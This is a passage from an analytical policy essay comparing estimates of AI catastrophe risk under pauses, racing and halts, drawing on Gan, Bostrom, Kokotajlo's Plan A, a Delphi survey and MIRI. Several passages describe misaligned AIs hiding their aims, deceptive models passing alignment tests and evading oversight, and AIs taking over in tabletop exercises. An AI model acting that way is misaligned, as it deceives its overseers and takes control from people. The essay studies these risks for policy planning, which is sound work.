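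The reason is Gan's assumption about step hazard, that an advance of a given size is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. This may be wrong, because a company moving twice as fast has half as long to test each model and might miss warning signs it would otherwise have caught.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the hazard rate from progress proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Each unit of progress also takes less time when the pace is faster, so its danger is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, speed doesn't change the danger of each unit. When ζ is greater than 1, step hazard is convex, meaning that it rises more than proportionally with speed, and hurrying makes every advance more dangerous.

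Suppose ζ is 2 in the zero-learning case and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent. After a 12-month pause at the start, companies move through the first levels of capability twice as fast as on the full-speed path, and through the last ones about 35 percent faster. The faster progress still cuts state hazard by 0.201, but it now adds about 0.29 of step hazard. Waiting adds another 0.028, which brings H to about 1.50 and the risk to nearly 78 percent. The pause now raises the risk by almost 3 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The benefit disappears once ζ exceeds about 1.6.

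A regulator could prevent the burst of speed by limiting research after the pause. A year later, companies could follow the original path at its original pace by using only an eighth of their computing power for capability research, instead of half. If safety research achieved nothing, the pause would add only the 0.028 from waiting, raising the risk from 75 to 75.7 percent. If safety research worked at the fitted rate and companies had moved their computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause, the risk would fall to about 15 percent.

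That looks like a good bet even for someone who doubts that safety research will achieve much. But it depends on the models in use at the start being fairly safe. Gan also counts only loss of control, and the cyberattacks and other misuse possible with existing models would add to the risk of waiting. The calculation also leaves out any rival who keeps going during the pause.

### The argument that faster growth is safer

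Trammell and Aschenbrenner take an economic approach and consider technology as a whole. They include risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, as well as AI, in existential risk. Their simplest model has only state hazard, which depends on the level of technology. If technology passes through every level once, faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous level.

If technology eventually makes the hazard rate fall towards zero fast enough to keep cumulative hazard finite, speeding up brings safety closer and raises the chance of survival. Otherwise, cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, so a temporary burst of speed can't make it more likely. Stopping for ever at a level where the hazard rate is above zero is the worst choice, because a constant hazard rate, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain.

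The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people mostly assert that advanced technology would be safer, without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that people give up a larger share of their income for safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as an economy develops, as pollution often does.

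Adding step hazard complicates this. At a pace of v, and with ζ equal to 2, each unit of progress carries a hazard of

h/v + k × v

Going slower raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when v is the square root of h/k, so the safest pace is zero only if h is exactly zero. In Gan's scenario, where the two terms are equal at full speed, full speed would be the safest pace without any learning.

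Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use this reasoning in a later version of their paper to conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In that version, they also write that convex step hazard can make the safest growth rate finite, but that the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The business newsletter 2PM quotes this passage in *Strategy* (2026) and concludes that pausing merely increases exposure once danger exists.

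That conclusion is too broad for AI, partly because slowing AI is different from slowing all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result applies when everything that affects the hazard accelerates in balance, and that slowing some technologies while supporting others could work better. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

They give a counterexample themselves, in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time, however fast technology moves. If the safety factor is 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years, and technology grows more slowly than (1 + t), cumulative hazard is finite and the world may survive. If technology grows faster than (1 + t), cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Gan's scenario is similar because safety knowledge builds up month by month,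 however capable the models are. So the disagreement about slowing AI is largely about whether safety comes from better technology or from more time.

The wealth argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that governments choose safety policy well. In the forum discussion of the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

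The effect of delay also depends on the size of the background risk. In an illustrative simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a one-year standstill in all technology would add about 0.001 to cumulative hazard, and a 30-year standstill would add only 0.03, while Gan's example pause removes 0.875. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent halt than against a pause of a few years. McAleese's sensible rule is that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

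### Bostrom on how long to wait

Waiting has other downsides if the aim is broader than avoiding catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest and best lives. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die of something else.

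The first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

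The threshold is that high only if there is no third option. Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall as safety research advances, and the best choice is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years. The wait is longest when safety research progresses steadily but fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile.

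As a simplified example, suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that chance by a fifth each year. Suppose also that people have an average of forty years left to live, which corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year. Waiting a year is then worthwhile, because it removes 4 points of launch risk and adds about 2 points of risk from ordinary deaths. After about three years, the launch risk is down to roughly 10 percent, and another year of waiting would add about as much risk as it removes. If research reduced the risk by only a fiftieth each year, the first year of waiting would remove just 0.4 points, and it would be better to launch at once.

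So someone who followed this reasoning perfectly would still launch with about a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Damon Binder got a similar result from an earlier model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

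Bostrom's overall advice is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This differs from Gan's basic result, in which an early pause is best. According to Gan, Bostrom's reason is that safety research may be more productive with stronger models to study. Gan tested this by letting research become three times as productive over the takeoff period. An immediate pause was still best unless half of the early knowledge also stopped being useful for later models, in which case the best time to start was month 9.2. Waiting until then lowered the risk by a further 3 points.

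Critics object to Bostrom's aim more than to his arithmetic. His calculation leaves out future generations, who account for most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper favours abhorrent in present circumstances. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned a second analysis of the timing that would minimise existential risk, but put it off. Planners concerned with the remaining risk should therefore not use his waiting times as estimates of the safest date.

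### Racing

These calculations assume that somebody can choose the pace of AI development. Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* what pace three competing companies would choose. Each wants to lead because the leader has the best chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all three stand to gain, but each counts only its own share of that loss.

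The three companies race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one rule limited research at all three and was set to maximise their combined gains, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. Even considering only their own interests, the companies would be better off going much more slowly if they could be sure they would all do so.

Most of the difference comes from the prize. Without it, each company would accept another month of delay if that reduced cumulative hazard by 0.0075. When they compete for the prize, each requires a reduction of 0.083, about eleven times as much. Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that real companies will race that fast. The 4.1 percent also depends on safety research reducing hazard at the fitted rate for almost six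 years, which would leave it at about 0.3 percent of its original level.

A company that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Audits don't change the incentive to race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, though the audits could lower the risk by improving safety work. Making every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, still far above the risk under a common limit on speed.

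Gan also finds that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign competitors would benefit from what they did publish.

Other racing models give broadly similar results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technical factors. In a two-company model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan summarises, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. This matters in practice when companies already have models much stronger than the ones they sell.

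### Inputs nobody has measured

The most important unknown is how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan points out that nobody has measured this. The 8.3 percent a month is only the figure that makes two judgments by the AI Futures Project consistent with each other. Amodei argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, which is encouraging, but he doesn't estimate how much that research reduces the risk.

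It is also unclear how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. In Gan's basic scenario, everything researchers learn from early models protects against later ones. If half of that protection disappears over the takeoff period, an immediate 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. If a method worked on weak models but failed completely on strong ones, an early pause would be almost useless.

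Gan divides the full-speed hazard equally between state and step hazard but has no data to support that split. Slowing down without learning anything would add little exposure if nearly all the hazard were step hazard, but it would be much more dangerous if nearly all of it were state hazard. Nobody has measured ζ either, so nobody knows whether a burst of progress after a pause would lower the risk or raise it.

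The calculations also cover only the takeoff period. Gan assumes that the danger is over when it ends, perhaps because a highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, late delays become more valuable, because the knowledge gained protects people for longer, but the 75 and 40 percent figures leave out part of the risk.

In tests, OpenAI's safeguards reduced a model's tendency to break into infrastructure a hundredfold, a rare measurement of what safeguards can do. If they reduced every hazard that much, the effect would equal more than four years of research at Gan's fitted rate. But the result covers only one kind of behaviour, and nobody knows whether the safeguards would work as well on a stronger model.

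## Compare the estimates of what remains under each policy

Most published estimates of AI risk mix futures in which governments slow AI down with futures in which they do nothing. A planner who knows that a slowdown is under way needs an estimate for that case alone. Few people have published one, and some of them helped design the policy they were judging.

### Plan A and its alternatives

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified US–China slowdown to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan goes ahead. He gave this estimate in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, and called the risk "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He still recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

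Under Plan D, for "default", companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead over China to work on safeguards, so any slowdown lasts a few months at most. Plan B adds attempts to hold China back, possibly by sabotage, and Plan S shuts AI development down. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continued.

Lifland and colleagues are a little more hopeful about what the United States could do alone. They think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The gap in capability is only 4 to 8 months, but much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so that progress would slow too. They expect a year used wisely would reduce the risk substantially compared with racing.

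Besides changing the timing, Plan A would have the two governments ban bursts of AI-driven self-improvement and make companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so no single group would control the strongest AI. Each side would also be able to destroy the data centres that the other built after the deal. For example, the United States might build its new ones in Mongolia, and China might build its in Canada. If the deal collapsed, destroying them would remove most of the compute overhang.

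The remaining 15 percent could come from several parts of the plan. Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade is long enough to solve alignment, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. The plan therefore relies on vast numbers of expert-level AIs to help, and misaligned ones might hide their aims until it was too late to act. The governments could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but Astral Codex Ten points out that once somebody can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, neither side could verify that the other was complying. Around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over things like nuclear weapons. If the AIs turned out not to be aligned, people might be unable to take that control back.

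The AI Futures Project has explored some of these possibilities in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten started from an informal US–China agreement to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others, but a few still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the governments restricted computing power without opening up the research, and several years later alignment had barely advanced. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

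The exercises are useful for finding ways a plan could fail. They provide little evidence of how likely failure is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. Even if the games were a fair sample of possible futures, three failures in ten games would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

It also matters whether Kokotajlo's 15 percent figure includes the chance that the deal collapses. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, and that a collapse leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time. If the figure includes that chance, collapse would account for 7.5 of the 15 percentage points. If the figure assumes that the deal holds, the total risk at signing would be 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 75 = 21 percent.

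The 15 percent risk estimate applies only if Plan A happens, which the group thinks has a 5 to 20 percent chance. If that chance is 10 percent and the risk in every other case is, say, 60 percent, the overall risk is 55.5 percent. A government should therefore not use the 15 percent estimate before a deal of this kind is in force.

### Delays from narrower measures

The measures that companies have started to try are much smaller, and the AI Futures Project has mainly estimated how much extra time they would provide. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models the waiting periods and the training delay from Amodei's November essay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make their models more capable.

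| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to the end of the takeoff period |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent cap on capability-research computing from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

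Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. The first row also generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the delays are only about a third as long as the upper limits from Häggström's simple arithmetic. The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues during it, although Lifland suspects the model slightly understates the effect.

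The cap is far more restrictive. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research, so a 15 percent limit would cut that by more than three quarters. The company would log and classify every job it ran, and an independent auditor would check the results. Work that improved both safety and capability would count towards the limit. Larsen and Dean still call the resulting year "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

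Gan's example gives a rough idea of how much these delays might reduce risk. If each month of delay helped as much as a month of pause at the start of the takeoff period, five months would lower a 75 percent risk to about 60 percent, and four weeks would lower it to about 72 percent. Waiting periods would probably reduce risk less, since most of their delay comes late in the takeoff period.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to take part. Amodei also talks of making the risks very small, but he barely mentions international coordination in the November essay. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown might be enough. They disagree largely about how close researchers are to aligning superintelligence. Lifland doubts that another year or two would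 be enough, even with AI speeding up the safety research. Neither essay gives a percentage for "very small".

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Specialists outside this debate have also estimated the risk that would remain after governments and companies act, though not after a slowdown in particular. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most senior person sway everyone else.

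The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by September 2030. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the answers, so a reported 12 percent could come from broad agreement or from some experts saying 2 percent and others 22.

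"Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A botnet of the kind Amodei described could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial run because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year.

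The experts answered for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", nobody adds any AI-specific safeguards, and 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. In the second, governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. All 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance, and five stayed above 10 percent:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design (12 percent, down from 21.5)
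- weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent, down from 21)
- environmental harm (12 percent)
- inequality and unemployment (11 percent)
- concentration of power (11 percent, down from 18)

The risk from misalignment fell by 8 points to 9 percent. The risk from competition between AI developers and between states fell more, from 16.6 to 7 percent.

These estimates of residual risk are based on a vaguely described policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different measures. Some may have been thinking of a slowdown, and others of safety testing or stricter liability. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work. The 12 percent for dangerous capabilities is therefore not an estimate of the risk left by a pause.

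Adding the figures up would also be a mistake, because twenty-four risks of at least 5 percent each come to at least 120 percent, which can't be a probability. The categories overlap, since an AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The risks are also likely to be correlated, because the same careless company or failed regulation could lead to several of them.

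If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 percent. If the catastrophes all happened only in the same few futures, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single estimate, about 12 percent. The experts did not estimate the joint probability, so the study doesn't show where the chance falls between these extremes.

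The individual figures may be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. Each expert also rated the risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. But those tournaments used a threshold of around 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the gap doesn't show which group is right.

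However, the last round ended eight months before the Hugging Face attack, so some of the experts might now give higher figures for misalignment.

### Survival stories

Another way to estimate the risk is to break it into smaller questions. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
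- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Its goals are dangerous, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these barriers fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. If each barrier has a 50 percent chance of holding after any earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

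The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If every barrier has a 90 percent chance of holding, the risk is 0.01 percent; if each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimistic end is unreasonable. They point out that even with an 80 percent chance that science or a ban would keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, the other two barriers would together need a 75 percent chance of success to hold the overall risk to 5 percent.

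They don't apply the method to a slowdown, but it is easy to adapt. Their time frame is a few thousand years, so a pause of a year or even a decade would not count as a ban. It could still help by giving researchers longer to work on the last two barriers, good goals and reliable oversight. In one of their examples, the four barriers have a 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chance of working, which leaves a risk of 21.6 percent. If a slowdown raised the chance of good goals from 50 to 70 percent and the chance of reliable oversight from 40 to 60 percent, the risk would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 8.6 percent.

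The multiplication works only if each probability takes account of the earlier failures. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and each barrier has an 80 percent chance of failing if it is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. Each barrier on its own then has a 50 percent chance of failing. But the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × (0.8^4 + 0.2^4), or about 20.6 percent, more than three times the 6.25 percent that independence would give. If three barriers have failed, safety is almost certainly hard, and the fourth has a 79 percent chance of failing.

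Such correlation seems likely for AI. A model good enough at deception to pass its alignment tests would probably also be good at evading oversight. Competitive pressure makes a ban difficult and also leaves less time for safety research. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each barrier faces separate challenges. This is true of many of the details, but the same rivalry or deceptive model could still cause two barriers to fail at once.

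One barrier can weaken another by working well. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest planning ahead so that an accident or a near miss leads to a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

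The method may also overstate the risk by leaving out other ways to survive. Its main benefit is that two people who disagree about the total can find out which barrier they disagree about.

### Why the estimates differ

The figures look more comparable than they are. The second row below is the example that Gan used.

| Source | Policy | Event | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
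| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Plan A | Total catastrophe | No date attached | Personal judgment | About 15% |
| Lifland and colleagues | US cap on assessed risk | Irreversible AI takeover | Takeoff period | Figures chosen as an example | About 40% |
| Larsen and Dean | 15% cap on capability-research computing | AI takeover | No date attached | Modelled delay, then judgment | No figure; a year's delay "most likely insufficient" |
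| Saeri and colleagues | Pragmatic mitigation | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | Five years to September 2030 | Average of expert judgments | At least 5% for each of 24 risks |
| Cappelen and colleagues | None specified | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of human autonomy | A few thousand years | Four probabilities multiplied | 0.01–66%, depending on the inputs |

Even "takeover" can mean several things. Lifland and colleagues note that it could begin when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or when more than a billion people are dead. The early definition gives a higher probability because some AIs that reached that point might go no further. The early definition is also vaguer, but governments might lose the power to intervene long before the late one applied.

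An estimate with a higher total risk can have a lower annual risk if it covers a longer period. A 12 percent risk over five years is about 2.6 percent a year, while Kokotajlo's 15 percent would be about 1.2 percent a year if it covered the 14 years to 2040.

Estimates of the remaining risk may depend more on people's general views about AI than on the policy. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in one tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3 percent. That is a fifth of the risk of total catastrophe that Kokotajlo expects to remain under the policy he likes best. Extinction is a narrower event than total catastrophe, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Someone who agreed with the forecasters might think a modest slowdown left very little risk, while someone who agreed with Kokotajlo would still be very worried after a successful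 treaty.

Comparisons within a single source are more trustworthy because the same people apply the same definitions to both cases. The Delphi experts expected less severe harm with pragmatic mitigation for all 24 risks, which is decent evidence that specialists think such measures help. The size of the improvement is less certain. The highest risks fell most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to fall.

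The estimated levels of remaining risk rest almost entirely on judgment, and neither the tabletop exercises nor the delay models test how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo's 15 percent could be halved or doubled without contradicting any observation.

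## Decide whether the analysis may treat the remaining risk as zero

An analyst who leaves out the remaining risk because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two is in effect setting it to zero. This common simplification does no harm if the decision would be the same either way. For AI, however, it could affect which slowdown a government chooses and how much it spends on preparedness.

### What MIRI claims for a halt

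The case for treating the remaining risk as zero is strongest for a halt with no end date. A fixed delay only postpones the step hazard of new models. If a halt instead lasts until someone shows that development can continue safely, companies build those models only after most of that hazard is gone.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a detailed case on behalf of MIRI for a global halt to dangerous AI development. Countries would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop such development everywhere. They would later use it to impose a halt until the field had "justified confidence" that it could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. In a US national project, the government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide. Under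 a light-touch approach, companies carry on much as they do now. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch approach | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

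None of these ratings is zero. Even a halt has a middling risk of lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting dictatorship. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper explains that any safe path needs some coordination, which leaves fewer parties in control of AI. Barnett and Scher also list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, and they pose the research question of what emergency plan governments and AI projects should have. MIRI claims that the other paths carry an unacceptable risk, but it does not claim that a halt carries none.

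Some of the risk also comes before the halt. MIRI suggests that an AI disaster might persuade governments to use the off switch. In that case, emergency services would have to deal with the disaster before the policy meant to prevent it had begun.

### When a simple model is enough

Barnett and Scher's table ranks policies without giving probabilities, and a ranking is enough for some decisions. Suppose that racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and a slowdown leaves 15 percent. An analyst who rounds the 15 percent down to zero will conclude that the slowdown removes 75 percentage points of risk instead of 60. If the slowdown's other downsides are as bad as 20 points of risk, it is worthwhile either way. Rounding changes the answer only if those downsides are as bad as 60 to 75 points.

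Treating the remaining risk as zero may be good enough for deciding whether to slow down at all, but it works badly for choosing between slowdowns because it can't show how much slowing is enough. Suppose a cheap one-year pause leaves a 40 percent risk and an expensive ten-year treaty leaves 15 percent. If the analyst sets both risks to zero, the two options look equally safe. The analyst then recommends the pause because it costs less, without noticing that it leaves 25 percentage points more risk.

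### Very small is not zero

Some people who want to slow AI do not expect to eliminate the risk. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and whether they withhold those that show problems, so good choices could make the risks very small. But he also expects well-built AI to help defend against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously, which implies that some risk would remain.

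A very small probability can still mean a large expected loss. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, which would justify a lot of preparation.

Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require China's cooperation. He says the AI Futures Project would like companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the two governments negotiate, partly because a pause would show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Development would then restart before anyone had shown that it was safe, and a government that planned on a halt until safety was proven would need to allow for that.

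### When waiting stops being worthwhile

It might be sensible to end even a perfectly enforced halt while some risk remains. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks that a wiser, better coordinated civilisation would delay superintelligence by at least several years. But if safe superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, waiting leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer.

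Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay exposes people alive today to a risk of death of up to 0.75 percent, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, a rough estimate of the existential risk from everything except AI is 0.1 percent a year. Another year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

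In the earlier example of Bostrom's reasoning, the launch risk started at 20 percent and fell by a fifth each year. With a death rate of 0.75 percent instead of Bostrom's 2.5 percent, it would be worth waiting eight years, which would leave a risk of about 3.4 percent. If only existential risk counted, the wait would be about 17 years and the remaining risk about 0.45 percent. In both cases, it is best to stop waiting before the risk reaches zero, because each year of research reduces the risk by less than the year before, while the harm from waiting another year stays much the same. Carlsmith therefore warns against insisting on a formal proof of safety, or near-total agreement, before development resumes.

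A real halt would also leave some risk, because better training methods would let hidden projects do more with few chips. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Training methods would probably improve more slowly during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although AI could speed up the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous projects for at least a few years.

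Showing that a new model is safe would be difficult too. Inspectors would need to know how the company built it, and rival governments might not trust international inspectors with those secrets. If an inspector was secretly working for China, any hidden Chinese project would get the American methods, making the halt even harder to maintain.

A government in this position might reasonably relax its safety standard if unapproved projects were about to overtake it, or if it decided that the halt was concentrating too much power or giving dictatorships too much of an advantage. Carlsmith concludes that the downsides of restraint could outweigh its benefits while "significant residual misalignment risk remains". People who decided to proceed despite that known danger would need an estimate of how large it was.

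### Resilience as the main defence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want to prepare for failure, although they worry much less about superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The Hugging Face attack makes this claim harder to believe, but their argument for resilience doesn't depend on the claim.

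Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm. Much of it has to be built in advance, so it overlaps with preparedness. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening democratic institutions, hiring more technical experts in government, setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report accidents and protecting whistleblowers. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They also favour more competition, open model releases and several regulators instead of one, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A planner who takes that danger seriously could adopt the other measures without these three.

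*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that limiting who has access to powerful AI might gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. It warns that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the limits, and that the damage would be greater if the government had relied on them and neglected other defences. The paper favours funding AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, screening orders for synthetic biological material, and tracking dangerous substances. These defences would work whichever model an attacker used.

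This is a good argument against depending on one barrier, but a weaker one against slowing down. The few months are an estimate of how long existing capabilities can be kept out of other people's hands, and an international halt on building stronger models could last longer. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defence can keep up, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. The two approaches can complement each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and a slowdown would give them even more.

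### How much preparedness is worth

How much emergency planners lose by treating the remaining risk as zero depends on how much of that risk is survivable, because nobody can stockpile for extinction.

Suppose that a slowdown leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, as Kokotajlo estimates for Plan A, and that people would survive in a third of those cases. If preparedness reduced the losses in the survivable cases by 30 percent, the average saving would be

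0.15 × 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.015

or 1.5 percent of the loss from a full catastrophe. For simplicity, this counts every catastrophe as equally costly before preparedness. If the loss were $10 trillion, preparedness would be worth up to $150 billion. An analyst who had set the remaining risk to zero would get zero for the saving as well, and might advise the government to cancel the programme.

Now suppose that 99 percent of the remaining risk is extinction. The saving becomes 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.00045, or $4.5 billion on the same scale. Lowering the total risk by 0.05 percentage points would save more. Most of the money should then go to prevention, perhaps by making the slowdown longer or stricter. But this conclusion depends on counting the remaining 15 percent risk, because someone who set it to zero would see no reason to spend more on prevention either.

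Some preparedness measures, such as breaking up a botnet early, could also stop a catastrophe while it was still growing. If they stopped 2 percent of the cases that would otherwise end in extinction, they would reduce extinction risk by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if extinction were no worse than any other catastrophe, this reduction would be worth more than six times the saving in the survivable cases.

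The survivable share also depends on which estimate the planner uses. Kokotajlo's 15 percent is for total catastrophe, so treating a third of it as survivable may overstate the survivable share. The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe is much lower, and humanity could survive many disasters of that size. A planner who starts from Kokotajlo's figure should probably add the risk of these smaller catastrophes to it.

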